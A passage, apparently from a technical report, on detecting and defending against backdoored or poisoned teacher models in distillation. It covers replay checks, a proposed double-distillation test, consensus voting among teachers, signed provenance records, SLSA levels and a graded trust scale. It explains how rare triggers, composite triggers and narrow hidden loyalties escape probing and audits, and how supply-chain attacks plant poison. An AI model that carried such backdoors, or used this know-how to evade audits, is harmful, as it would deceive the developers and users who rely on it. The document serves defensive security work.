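| 5 of 45 | 3 | 11% | 22% |
| 5 of 45 | 15 | 11% | 156% |
| 41 of 45 | 3 | 91% | 182% |
| 45 of 45 | 3 | 100% | 200% |

The option with the least extra training produces only three results, which are too few for the method to find an honest group. Jia and colleagues suggest having each of the three servers repeat every job five times, which produces the 15 results in the table's second row but raises the extra training from 22 to 156 percent.

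A single tampered step is the worst case for the client. If the attacker has to reinforce the backdoor in 10 of the 45 stretches to keep the model from forgetting it, five random checks have a 73 percent chance of including at least one of them.

Bitwise reproducible training reduces the computation these checks require. The client can compare digests and needs only one honest repeat of each stretch, so checking 11 percent of the run takes 11 percent more training computation, plus the overhead of making training reproducible. Partial checks can still miss tampering. Auditors who replay 1,000 of Open-1B's 80,957 steps have a 1.2 percent chance of including a particular altered step.

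Many distillations are so short that the developer can repeat the whole run instead of sampling from it. With 3,000 responses in batches of 30, two passes through the corpus take 200 steps, a tenth the length of one stretch in the example.

### Why a poisoned teacher passes this test

Suppose a client has several servers each train a student on a transfer corpus that contains a poisoned teacher's answers. Every honest server trains on the planted answers, so their students acquire the backdoor to a similar degree and form the tight group. If one server removed the planted answers first, its student would be the outlier, and the test might flag the only server that had protected the client.

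Jia and colleagues also found that honest servers still passed the test when the starting weights already contained a backdoor. This is the correct result, because the servers followed their instructions. Like an exact replay, the method checks the company that trains the student, not a teacher, corpus or base model that the client supplies to every server.

### A double-distillation test for teachers

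To test a teacher, the developer has to change only the teacher. The following design combines published parts. It is the nearest counterpart of diverse double-compiling that allows for ordinary variation, but no published test of the complete design seems to exist.

1. Choose one base model, one set of prompts and one training program, and fix the student's starting weights.
2. Have the suspect teacher and at least two independent teachers answer all the prompts. Collect human-written answers to the same prompts as another corpus.
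3. Train several students on each corpus, changing only the seed that determines the order of the examples.
4. Give every student the same large set of test prompts (probes). Flag those on which the suspect teacher's students differ from all the others by more than students of one teacher differ among themselves.
5. Give the flagged prompts to the suspect teacher, and have a person read the answers of both teacher and students.

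Wheeler's proof assumes that clean versions produce identical results. This design instead tests for a difference that ordinary variation does not explain, and the pattern across the groups suggests where the difference comes from.

| Suspect teacher's students | Independent teachers' students | Students without a teacher | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd behavior | Normal | Normal | The suspect teacher |
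| Odd behavior | Odd behavior | Normal | Something the teachers share |
| Odd behavior | Odd behavior | Odd behavior | The prompts or the students' base model |
| Normal | Normal | Odd behavior | The human-written answers |

The developer should also compare the teachers directly, which would take less work. But comparing students can reveal a backdoor that is dormant in the teacher, or a bias that is rare in the teacher and common in its students. The students also share a vocabulary and starting weights, so the developer can compare their logits and weights as well as their text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* reviews methods that could help with these comparisons.

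This 2026 paper compares ways of turning the difference between a suspect model and a reference model into ranked lists of words. It scores each method by how high it ranks the backdoor's known target word, so a developer who doesn't know that word would have to judge which listed words matter.

In the closest published experiment, Sumit and colleagues trained students with and without the suspect teacher and repeated some runs with different seeds. They did not include an independent clean teacher.

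### Measuring ordinary variation

All the students should start from the same base model, because separately pretrained models differ too much. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that two models' refusal rates on individual prompts correlated at 0.984 when the models came from the same pretraining run, but only at 0.811 when they came from two runs on the same data.

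Students of the same teacher can differ in how selectively they respond to the trigger over other odd strings. Sumit and colleagues trained three students per teacher in two model families, changing the order of training and which prompts carried the trigger. The standard deviation of the students' selectivity averaged between 0.012 and 0.087, depending on the family and the trigger's position. If the standard deviation is 0.087, the difference between two students has a standard deviation of 0.087 × √2 = 0.12, so chance variation could easily produce a gap of 0.1. If it is 0.012, the same gap would be about six standard deviations. A developer with only one student per teacher can't estimate this variation, and so can't tell which case applies.

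*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) uses repeated seeds to set a threshold. In its scenario, a consumer protection authority hires a company to train an image classifier, then checks the model for a backdoor that responds to a whole category of unfamiliar pictures. The authority first trains 14 clean and 14 poisoned models on its own machines. It computes each model's median distance from the clean models and chooses the threshold that best separates the two groups.

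With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, the method misclassified 2 of the 28 models when the researchers compared them on standard test images. It classified all 28 correctly when the models were trained on deliberately altered images, which makes their decisions more stable. The authority knows the clean dataset and can train as many clean models as it needs, whereas a developer can get clean students only from teachers it already trusts.

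### Rare triggers and probe coverage

The main weakness of the double-distillation test is that someone has to ask the right question. If one prompt in a million carries the trigger, the chance that 100,000 random probes include it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 = 0.095, or 9.5 percent.

It would take about three million probes to have a 95 percent chance of including the trigger at least once. Even then, a student that responds to the trigger only 24 percent of the time, as one with a composite backdoor did, would probably answer a single triggered probe normally.

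Testing a model based on guesses about its hidden behavior doesn't work reliably either. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models to favor one politician under narrow conditions, and fixed sets of test prompts never revealed the favoritism unless the auditors knew whom the model favored.

Coverage is much better for triggers that someone has inserted into the transfer corpus, if the developer uses prompts from that corpus as probes. In the main experiments by Sumit and colleagues, 5 percent of the prompts carried the trigger, so 100 randomly chosen prompts would have a 99.4 percent chance of including it. Random probes are also fairly likely to include the composite triggers in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*. Their three words occur together in 128 of Alpaca's roughly 52,000 prompts, so 1,000 randomly chosen prompts would have about a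 91 percent chance of including at least one of those 128. An attacker could lower that chance by requiring more words.

The calculation is too pessimistic if prompts that only resemble the trigger also produce a difference. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* relies on this effect. It fine-tunes a trusted model, in effect the student, to reproduce the activations of the suspect model, its teacher, on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts rarely contain the trigger, so the student learns the teacher's normal behavior but not its backdoor. The developer then searches for the backdoor by looking for other prompts on which the two models still differ.

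The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts by how far the activations differed, measured in standard deviations above ordinary prompts. For the backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, triggering prompts scored 204 and related harmless prompts scored 3.7. For the backdoor triggered by openly racist prompts, the scores were 10.4 and 0.5, so the related prompts hardly stood out. The researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. This is plausible for a topic like Harry Potter, but a large collection may contain nothing close to a meaningless string such as "tq".

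### Honest differences and the cost of more teachers

Two clean teachers can differ in style, knowledge and willingness to refuse, and the test will flag many of these differences. Suppose, for illustration, that each teacher's students behave unusually on 2 percent of prompts for harmless reasons, and that these prompts rarely overlap between teachers. Comparing the suspect with one independent teacher then flags about 4,000 of 100,000 prompts. With a second independent teacher, the developer can ignore prompts on which only one of the independent teachers is unusual, which leaves about 2,000. Adding a third or fourth teacher hardly helps, because the remaining prompts reflect the suspect's own harmless peculiarities.

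Someone then has to find perhaps one triggered prompt among the 2,000. Control strings can help with this search. If a student refuses a harmless request, the developer can remove or replace one unusual word at a time and see whether the refusal disappears. A difference in policy would usually persist through such changes, so a difference that depends on one irrelevant word is worth investigating.

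If all the teachers share the backdoor, the test will not detect it, no matter how many teachers are used. Separately developed models already have many errors in common.

Training the additional students takes little compute for a small distillation. Three teachers and the human-written answers make four corpora, and training five students on each takes 20 runs. At the earlier estimate of under four minutes per pass for a student of Open-1B's size, 20 passes take less than 80 minutes on one GPU. Probing takes more compute, because sending 100,000 probes to each of the 20 students requires two million responses. The developer can reduce this number by sending all the probes to one student per corpus and testing the others only on prompts that look suspicious.

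A smaller trial run before a large distillation can save money, but it may miss the backdoor. In the experiments by Sumit and colleagues, 60 triggered prompts were too few for Qwen students to learn the backdoor, and a trial with a fifth of the corpus would contain only about 30.

The independent teachers are the hardest cost to reduce because they must be about as capable as the suspect. A developer who has two of them could also use both, together with the suspect, to produce the corpus.

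### Outvoting a bad teacher

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) combine several teachers so that no single one decides what the student learns. They take datasets for the same task from different suppliers and fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each to produce the teachers. The teachers then jointly write new answers to all the prompts, one token at a time, and a fresh student trains on these answers.

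Averaging the teachers' probabilities would weaken a planted behavior but not block it. Narang and colleagues instead use rules that require agreement:

- The minimum rule takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives each token, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
- The base-relative rule looks at how each teacher's probability differs from the base model's. If all the teachers moved in the same direction, it keeps the smallest change. Otherwise it returns to the base model's value. It then rescales the results.

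In an example with invented numbers, teacher 1 has a planted tendency to refuse a harmless question.

| Token | Base model | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Teacher 3 | Average | Minimum rule | Base-relative rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Sorry | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Lyon | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

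The average leaves "Sorry" at 0.25, while both rules lower it to about the base model's level. Neither rule lowers it as far as the clean teachers' 0.04 or 0.05, because teacher 1 can still block an improvement that the other teachers share.

Narang and colleagues tested whether students keep a skill that the sources share while losing behavior that only some of them teach.

| Unwanted behavior | Sources | Rule | Shared skill in the student | Unwanted behavior in the student |
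|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed word at the start of each answer | Two, each with its own word | Minimum | Ended 94.1% of answers with a joke | None in 320 answers |
| Hidden preference for an animal, passed on through number lists | Two, each with its own animal | Base-relative | Ended 86.2% of answers with a joke | 0.55 percentage points above the base model |
| Bad medical advice | Four, of which one to three were bad | Base-relative | Identified 86.4–87.5% of users' intents correctly | 2.5–5.0% of medical answers |

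The animal experiment shows that requiring sources to agree can suppress a trait that nobody could see in the corpus. The two sources carried different traits, so the experiment does not quite test one bad source among several clean ones. In the medical experiment, one clean teacher out of four was enough to keep bad advice rare, because the rule requires all the teachers to agree on a change.

Requiring unanimity also discards useful skills that one source lacks. When only three of four sources taught the joke, it appeared in none of 128 answers under the minimum rule. With a quorum rule, which uses the third-highest probability instead of the lowest, it appeared in 104. But when Narang and colleagues applied a quorum of three to the medical sources, the share of bad answers rose from 1 to 16 to 45 percent as the number of bad teachers increased from one to three. The developer therefore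 has to guess how many teachers might share a fault.

The method is also harder to use with teachers from different companies. Its rules compare probabilities token by token, so the teachers need a common vocabulary, and honest teachers that word their answers differently may block each other. When Narang and colleagues had one source introduce its jokes with "Joke:" and another with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept only 5 of 128. Giving tokens credit when they begin similar phrases raised this to 111, but the researchers say richer differences in expression will need more work.

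Within each experiment, all the fine-tuned teachers also came from the same base model. If that model has a backdoor, the teachers may agree on the planted answer, and even if they disagree, the base-relative rule would fall back on that answer. Narang and colleagues add that one attacker could pose as several suppliers, and that they did not test suppliers who adapt their data to the rule. None of the unwanted behaviors in the table depended on a secret trigger, so the method's effect on backdoors can still only be inferred.

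That inference is fairly favorable. The teachers vote on every answer in the corpus, including answers to triggered prompts, so the developer does not have to guess the trigger. If a trigger never appears in the corpus, the teachers don't vote on any answers to prompts containing it. But the student then trains only on the teachers' text, which passed on few backdoors in the experiments without triggered prompts.

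### Voting on whole answers

Teachers with different vocabularies can still score one another's complete answers. *Beyond Trusting Trust* proposes this for code. Several models each write a solution, and each model scores the others' solutions by the average log-probability it assigns per token. The developer uses the solution that the other models score highest. If one model inserts malicious code, the others should give its solution a lower score.

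The paper reports no experiments, and it assumes that the models have different origins and that the malicious part is large relative to the whole. An example with invented numbers shows why size matters. Suppose ordinary tokens have a log-probability of −0.5 and five malicious tokens have −8 each:

20-token solution: (15 × −0.5 + 5 × −8) / 20 = −2.4

200-token solution: (195 × −0.5 + 5 × −8) / 200 = −0.7

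The short solution stands out clearly from the usual −0.5, but the long one could be mistaken for slightly unusual honest code. The method could also miss an attack that omits something programmers often forget, such as a security check, because code without it may score as normal under the other models.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) gives voting on whole answers a firmer theoretical basis. Its algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and is more likely to accept it if other models could also have produced it. After a set number of rejections, it abstains. The resulting risk is comparable to that of the safest models in the group, even though nobody knows which ones they are, but the algorithm may abstain often. When Narang and colleagues tried this kind of voting on the sources with different opening words, it abstained on every request because no complete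 answer was acceptable under both models.

### Outvoting is not detection

Voting can protect a student without revealing which teacher is bad. Egan and colleagues note that the consensus method keeps a hidden trait from being expressed but does not stop a model from learning it from an individual dataset. The bad teacher still has the trait, and a developer who later uses that teacher alone has no protection.

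With detection, a developer who confirms a trigger can reject the teacher and warn other users, but has to find the trigger first. Voting requires no such search, but it needs several sufficiently independent teachers every time someone builds a corpus.

The voting record could help identify a suspicious teacher. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends consensus sampling by tracking how often the group accepts each model's answers, giving less weight to suspicious models and excluding those it identifies as unsafe for a task. However, a teacher's low acceptance rate could also result from an unusual style or from better knowledge than the other teachers have. A backdoored teacher that misbehaves on one prompt in a million would have an almost perfect record. The developer should therefore read the answers the group rejected before drawing conclusions from a teacher's overall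 rate.

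## Signed provenance records and what each level says about a teacher

Developers need several independent teachers to compare them or outvote a poisoned one. A developer with only one teacher can still check what its maker has recorded about it. Checking a signed record takes far fewer resources than a replay but requires trusting the signer, so standards grade records by how hard they are to falsify.

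### Signing a record and checking it

A model usually consists of several files, such as the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, so its maker lists each file's digest in a manifest and signs the whole list with a secret key. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, distinguishes three kinds of signed claim:

- Integrity: identity A produced a model with this digest.
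- Provenance: identity A produced it by this process from these inputs.
- Property: identity A vouches that it has some property, such as a certain benchmark score.

Makers can sign a model without having to guard a secret key for years. With Sigstore, a set of open-source signing tools, a training job proves its identity to a certificate authority and receives a certificate valid for about ten minutes. The job signs the model, discards the key and records the signature in a public log. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends this for every training pipeline, partly because a company that monitors the log can spot a rogue insider signing models in its name.

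A developer who downloads the model then checks four things:

1. The signer is someone the developer's policy trusts for this model.
2. The signature on the manifest is valid.
3. The digests of the downloaded files match those in the manifest.
4. The other claims satisfy the policy, for example that the training data came from an approved list.

A program can do all this in little more time than it takes to read the files. A false statement with a valid signature still passes, and CoSAI's remedy is to trust that signer less in future.

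Many programs skip the checks. Ryan (2026), in *Package managers have an integrity problem*, simulated a compromised repository for 25 of the programs that developers use to download software components, and only two verified every package. The signing tools can also be faulty. In November 2026 the security company Chainguard found that Sigstore accepted a defective public key for which one fixed signature was valid for every message. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* explains that an attacker who stole a single login token could have kept signing new files indefinitely under an expired certificate. Sigstore's maintainers fixed the flaw the day they received the report.

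### SLSA's build levels

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is the best-known scale for build records. Google developed it from its internal controls and published it in 2021. The levels in its Build track depend mainly on the build platform, the service that runs the build and, from L2 up, signs the record. For a student model, the build platform would be the service that runs the training.

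| Build level | Requirement | Whom it stops | Whom it does not stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nobody | Everybody |
| L1 | A record of who built the file, how, and from what main input | People who make honest mistakes, such as releasing the wrong version | Anyone willing to forge the record |
| L2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Someone who alters the file or the record after the build | Someone who can interfere with the build while it runs |
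| L3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key out of their reach | Insiders, other customers of the platform and holders of stolen passwords who try to interfere with the build | A malicious maker, or someone who poisons an input |

Platform administrators are a separate risk. *Threats & mitigations*, written for an earlier version of SLSA, leaves consumers to judge whether a platform has enough controls on its own staff.

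An attack in May 2026 succeeded on a build platform that met L2 but not L3. According to SLSA (2026), attackers published 84 malicious files under the name of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. They proposed a change to the project, and an automatic check ran their code with the project's permissions. The code planted malicious files in a shared cache. When the official release process read the cache, the malicious code stole a login token from the machine's memory and published the packages. The packages' attestations had valid signatures and named the correct repository and release process. L3's rule against shared caches would have blocked this route.

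Distillation pipelines can have the same weakness. A developer may store the teacher's responses and train several students on them later. If another job can write to that store, an attacker can replace 150 responses, and an L2 record would still correctly name the teacher, the code and the platform.

Each SLSA level covers a single build, so a student with an L3 record can have a teacher with no record. SLSA explains that if a level also depended on a file's inputs, nobody could reach it without starting at the beginning of the supply chain. The build platform only has to list inputs in the record on a best-effort basis. SLSA also doesn't cover producers who deliberately make malicious software.

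SLSA's definitions help settle whether a transfer corpus counts as source. SLSA reserves "source" for material that people directly wrote or reviewed, and calls other build inputs dependencies. By these definitions, the teacher is a dependency, and so is a corpus of responses that nobody has read, which comes from its own build process.

Version 1.2 added a separate source track, which grades how people change source files. SLSA's *Source* sets out four levels:

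| Source level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| L1 | The files are in a version control system |
| L2 | The system keeps a permanent history, with evidence of who changed what and when |
| L3 | The system enforces the organization's own rules for changes |
| L4 | Two trusted people agree to every change |

These levels suit training code and prompts. At L4, an insider who wanted to add 150 triggered prompts would need a colleague's approval. The levels suit a transfer corpus less well. The guarantees start only when an organization adopts the track, so they do not cover data it imported earlier. An organization may also exempt a trusted program from review, such as a pipeline that adds a teacher's responses automatically. Even if people review the responses, they may approve number lists that pass on a trait.

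### Signatures and lineage records for models

The OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) applies the manifest method to models. The signature is a separate file, so the format works with any model format. Signers can use either Sigstore or their own keys.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalog as part of the publishing process. IBM signs its Granite models, though its *Signature verification* page still describes the feature as experimental. OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, Google's model hub, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload. Developers could already sign their Hugging Face uploads with their own keys in 2024, but *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reported that few did, probably because managing the keys is a chore.

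These signatures protect files but contain little information about training. A signature made at upload also cannot reveal edits made between training and release, so CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication.

Signed training records are harder to produce. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that training runs are long, difficult to isolate and often only partly scripted. Many training programs let people feed new data or code into a run that has already started, so a record generated at the beginning could be incomplete by the end.

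The C2PA standard, which people mainly use to document the origin of pictures and videos, also covers models. Under C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the record of a fine-tuned model lists two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. The guidance has no rule for distilled models and none yet for ensembles, which would include several teachers that write a corpus jointly. But it allows a record for each model output, with a link to the model and the prompt, which a developer could use to show which teacher wrote each response.

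It is still an open question where a student's record should mention its teacher, because the student contains none of the teacher's files. The student's signature is a poor place because it covers only the student's own files. Some developers of signing tools would name a model's parents in a bill of materials, an inventory of a product's components. The two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for a component's ancestors. Other developers would list the parent as an input in the SLSA build record.

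In a build record, the platform can log the files that a distillation job reads, whereas a developer who fills in an inventory by hand can leave out a teacher whose license forbids distillation. Either way, the transfer corpus should have its own record, with the digests of the teacher and the prompts. The student's record then needs only the digests of the corpus and the student's base model. On-policy distillation has no finished corpus, so the student's record has to list the teacher directly.

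### Admission gates

Records are useful only if someone acts on them. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a gate that every model has to pass before an organization trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. The maker signs six training claims and binds them to the model's digest:

- the datasets, with their versions and the rules for sampling from them
- the training code and configuration
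- the software libraries and environment
- the training settings, including random seeds
- the type of processor and its driver versions
- the start and end times, a checksum of the training logs, and digests of the results.

None of the six is specifically for a teacher, so a developer would have to include the teacher with the datasets. Tan and colleagues also record the seeds as hashes. An auditor can use a hash to check a seed that the maker reveals later, but needs the seed itself to replay the run.

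The gate checks signatures and file formats, scans any code that comes with the model, and then allows, quarantines or blocks the model. In one example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a file format that can run code while loading. The gate quarantines the model until a person has examined it. If a trial run in an isolated environment shows suspicious behavior, such as unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

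Tan and colleagues acknowledge that static checks cannot reliably find subtle backdoors. A poisoned teacher in a safe file format, with complete and truthful claims, could pass the gate. Their position paper describes a planned evaluation but has no results, so it gives no evidence of how many poisoned models the gate would stop.

Gates can already enforce simpler rules. *AI-BOM at Admission* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes a gate that rejected a correctly signed model because of the license in its bill of materials. A similar rule could block any student descended from a teacher its maker has recalled, if the student's record lists its ancestors.

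### A graded scale for teachers

SLSA grades builds and CoSAI grades signing practices, but neither scale is designed for teachers. The following scale is a new proposal that combines SLSA's levels with replay. Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | What the developer has | Added cost | Attacks excluded | Attacks left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | An unsigned file | None | None | All |
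| T1 | A signed file | Minutes of computing | Someone swaps or edits the file after signing | Anything that happened before signing |
| T2 | A signed training record from a hardened platform | Moving the training to such a platform | Someone edits the weights between training and release, or forges the record | Poison in the inputs, including unlisted ones; a dishonest platform |
| T3 | A record that outsiders have confirmed by a full replay | At least one more training run, plus the overhead of reproducibility | The trainer uses unlisted data, or the platform falsifies the record | Poison in the listed inputs; harmful random numbers; tampered software that everyone shares |
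| T4 | T3 for the teacher and all its ancestors | A replay of every ancestor | Someone hides unlisted data in an earlier generation | Poison in listed data that nobody recognizes; harmful random numbers; tampered software that everyone shares |

T1 takes so little computation that there is little excuse for stopping at T0. A teacher with 32 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills 64 gigabytes, and a computer that processes one gigabyte per second would need about a minute to compute the digests. If the maker is malicious, however, T1 does little more than identify the maker.

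At T2, the maker has to put the poison into the training inputs or code, which is still feasible. The 25 examples behind the Gibble advertisements would have passed, because a truthful record would have included the digest of the dataset that contained them. The maker could also train on data missing from the record, because SLSA lets a build download more files while it runs. T2 would be much stronger on a platform that blocked such downloads.

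T3 removes the need to trust the platform, but few existing teachers could reach it, and no large teacher can currently reach T4. Even at T4, shared tools remain a risk. For example, accurate records of every step would not have revealed the tampered "strip" in NixOS.

Consider an invented student with two teachers, A and C. Both teachers and the student started from the same base model, B. The same scale can grade every link in the chain:

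| Item | Made from | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Base model B | Data that its maker has not published | T1 |
| Teacher A | B and a published dataset | T2 |
| Teacher C | B and a private dataset, according to its web page | T1 |
| Transfer corpus | 2,000 answers from A and 1,000 from C | T3 |
| Student | B and the transfer corpus | T3 |

A customer who looked only at the student's own record would see T3, even though its weakest ancestor is at T1. Publishing both levels would be more honest than publishing either alone, because the lower level shows the worst case and the higher one shows that the developer did its own part properly.

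Replaying A's fine-tuning would raise A to T3 but leave the weakest ancestor at T1. Replacing C with a better-documented teacher would also leave the weakest ancestor at T1, because B is at that level too. To raise the weakest ancestor above T1, the developer would need a different base model for the student and both teachers, which in practice means finding new teachers.

If somebody finds a backdoor in C, the developer can look up the 1,000 answers C wrote, have A answer those prompts instead, and train a new student. If the backdoor is in B, a search of signed records for B's descendants will find A and the student but miss C, because only a web page connects C with B.

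### Hardware attestation as a substitute for replay

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot alter. The processor computes a digest of the program as it loads and signs a report of it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone can compare the reported digest with the approved program's digest. If the program also records digests of its training data and the finished weights, the report links the program, the data and the weights.

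Hardware attestation doesn't require anyone to repeat the training, so the training does not have to be deterministic. A full replay costs at least as much as the original run, so attestation is cheaper as long as the protected mode less than doubles the cost of training. An auditor can also check the attestation report without seeing the data, which helps when a maker is unwilling to publish the data.

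Attested training requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the chip's resistance to physical attack. On the scale for teachers, it would fall between T2 and T3, because it removes the need to trust the platform's operator but gives outsiders no result of their own to compare. The approved program must also reject any data added during the run, and the protection must cover every processor involved. Poison in the approved data would remain, as it does after a replay. A training run can't be attested after it ends, so the method can't be used on existing teachers.

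Such reports fit the C2PA standard, which allows a model's record to include evidence about the devices and software that created it. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (September 2026) applies hardware attestation to running a finished model instead of training one. A company releases its confidential weights to a customer's machine only if the machine's report matches an approved program. API providers could adapt this to show that a model with a particular digest wrote the responses in a transfer corpus, which a developer otherwise has to take on trust.

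### When the signer is the attacker

Signing a teacher model does little to prevent poisoning, because a signature mainly proves who supplied the model. Google (2025) argues that users can trust a signed model if its training infrastructure is trustworthy, but trustworthy infrastructure can still be used to train on poisoned data.

Provenance records can also help investigators trace the source of the poison after an attack. In December 2024, attackers released malicious versions of Ultralytics, a software package for computer vision. The first batch went through the project's own release process and had valid attestations. A later batch, which the attackers uploaded with a stolen access token, had none, so investigators could tell the two apart (Nesbitt, 2026, *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). Similarly, if a poisoned teacher matches its maker's signature, investigators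 can focus on how the maker trained and released it, and if it doesn't, they can start with the hub or the download.

Records also make a recall possible. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes GUAC, which combines bills of materials and attestations into a graph. When somebody announces a vulnerability, people can search the graph for affected products. This is especially useful in distillation, because deleting a poisoned teacher doesn't change the students already trained on its outputs.

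A signature can also deter some attackers. Under SLSA, L2 is meant to discourage people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. A false statement about training data is also stronger evidence against a maker who signed it. Signing deters anonymous attackers less, because a Sigstore identity may be only an email address. Someone who opens a new account for every poisoned teacher loses little when developers stop trusting the old one. Developers can accept teachers only from signers with an established reputation, but this excludes honest newcomers.

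This helps only after somebody notices the backdoor, which could take years if the trigger is rare. A developer should therefore keep the transfer corpus and its records for as long as anyone uses the student or a model distilled from it.
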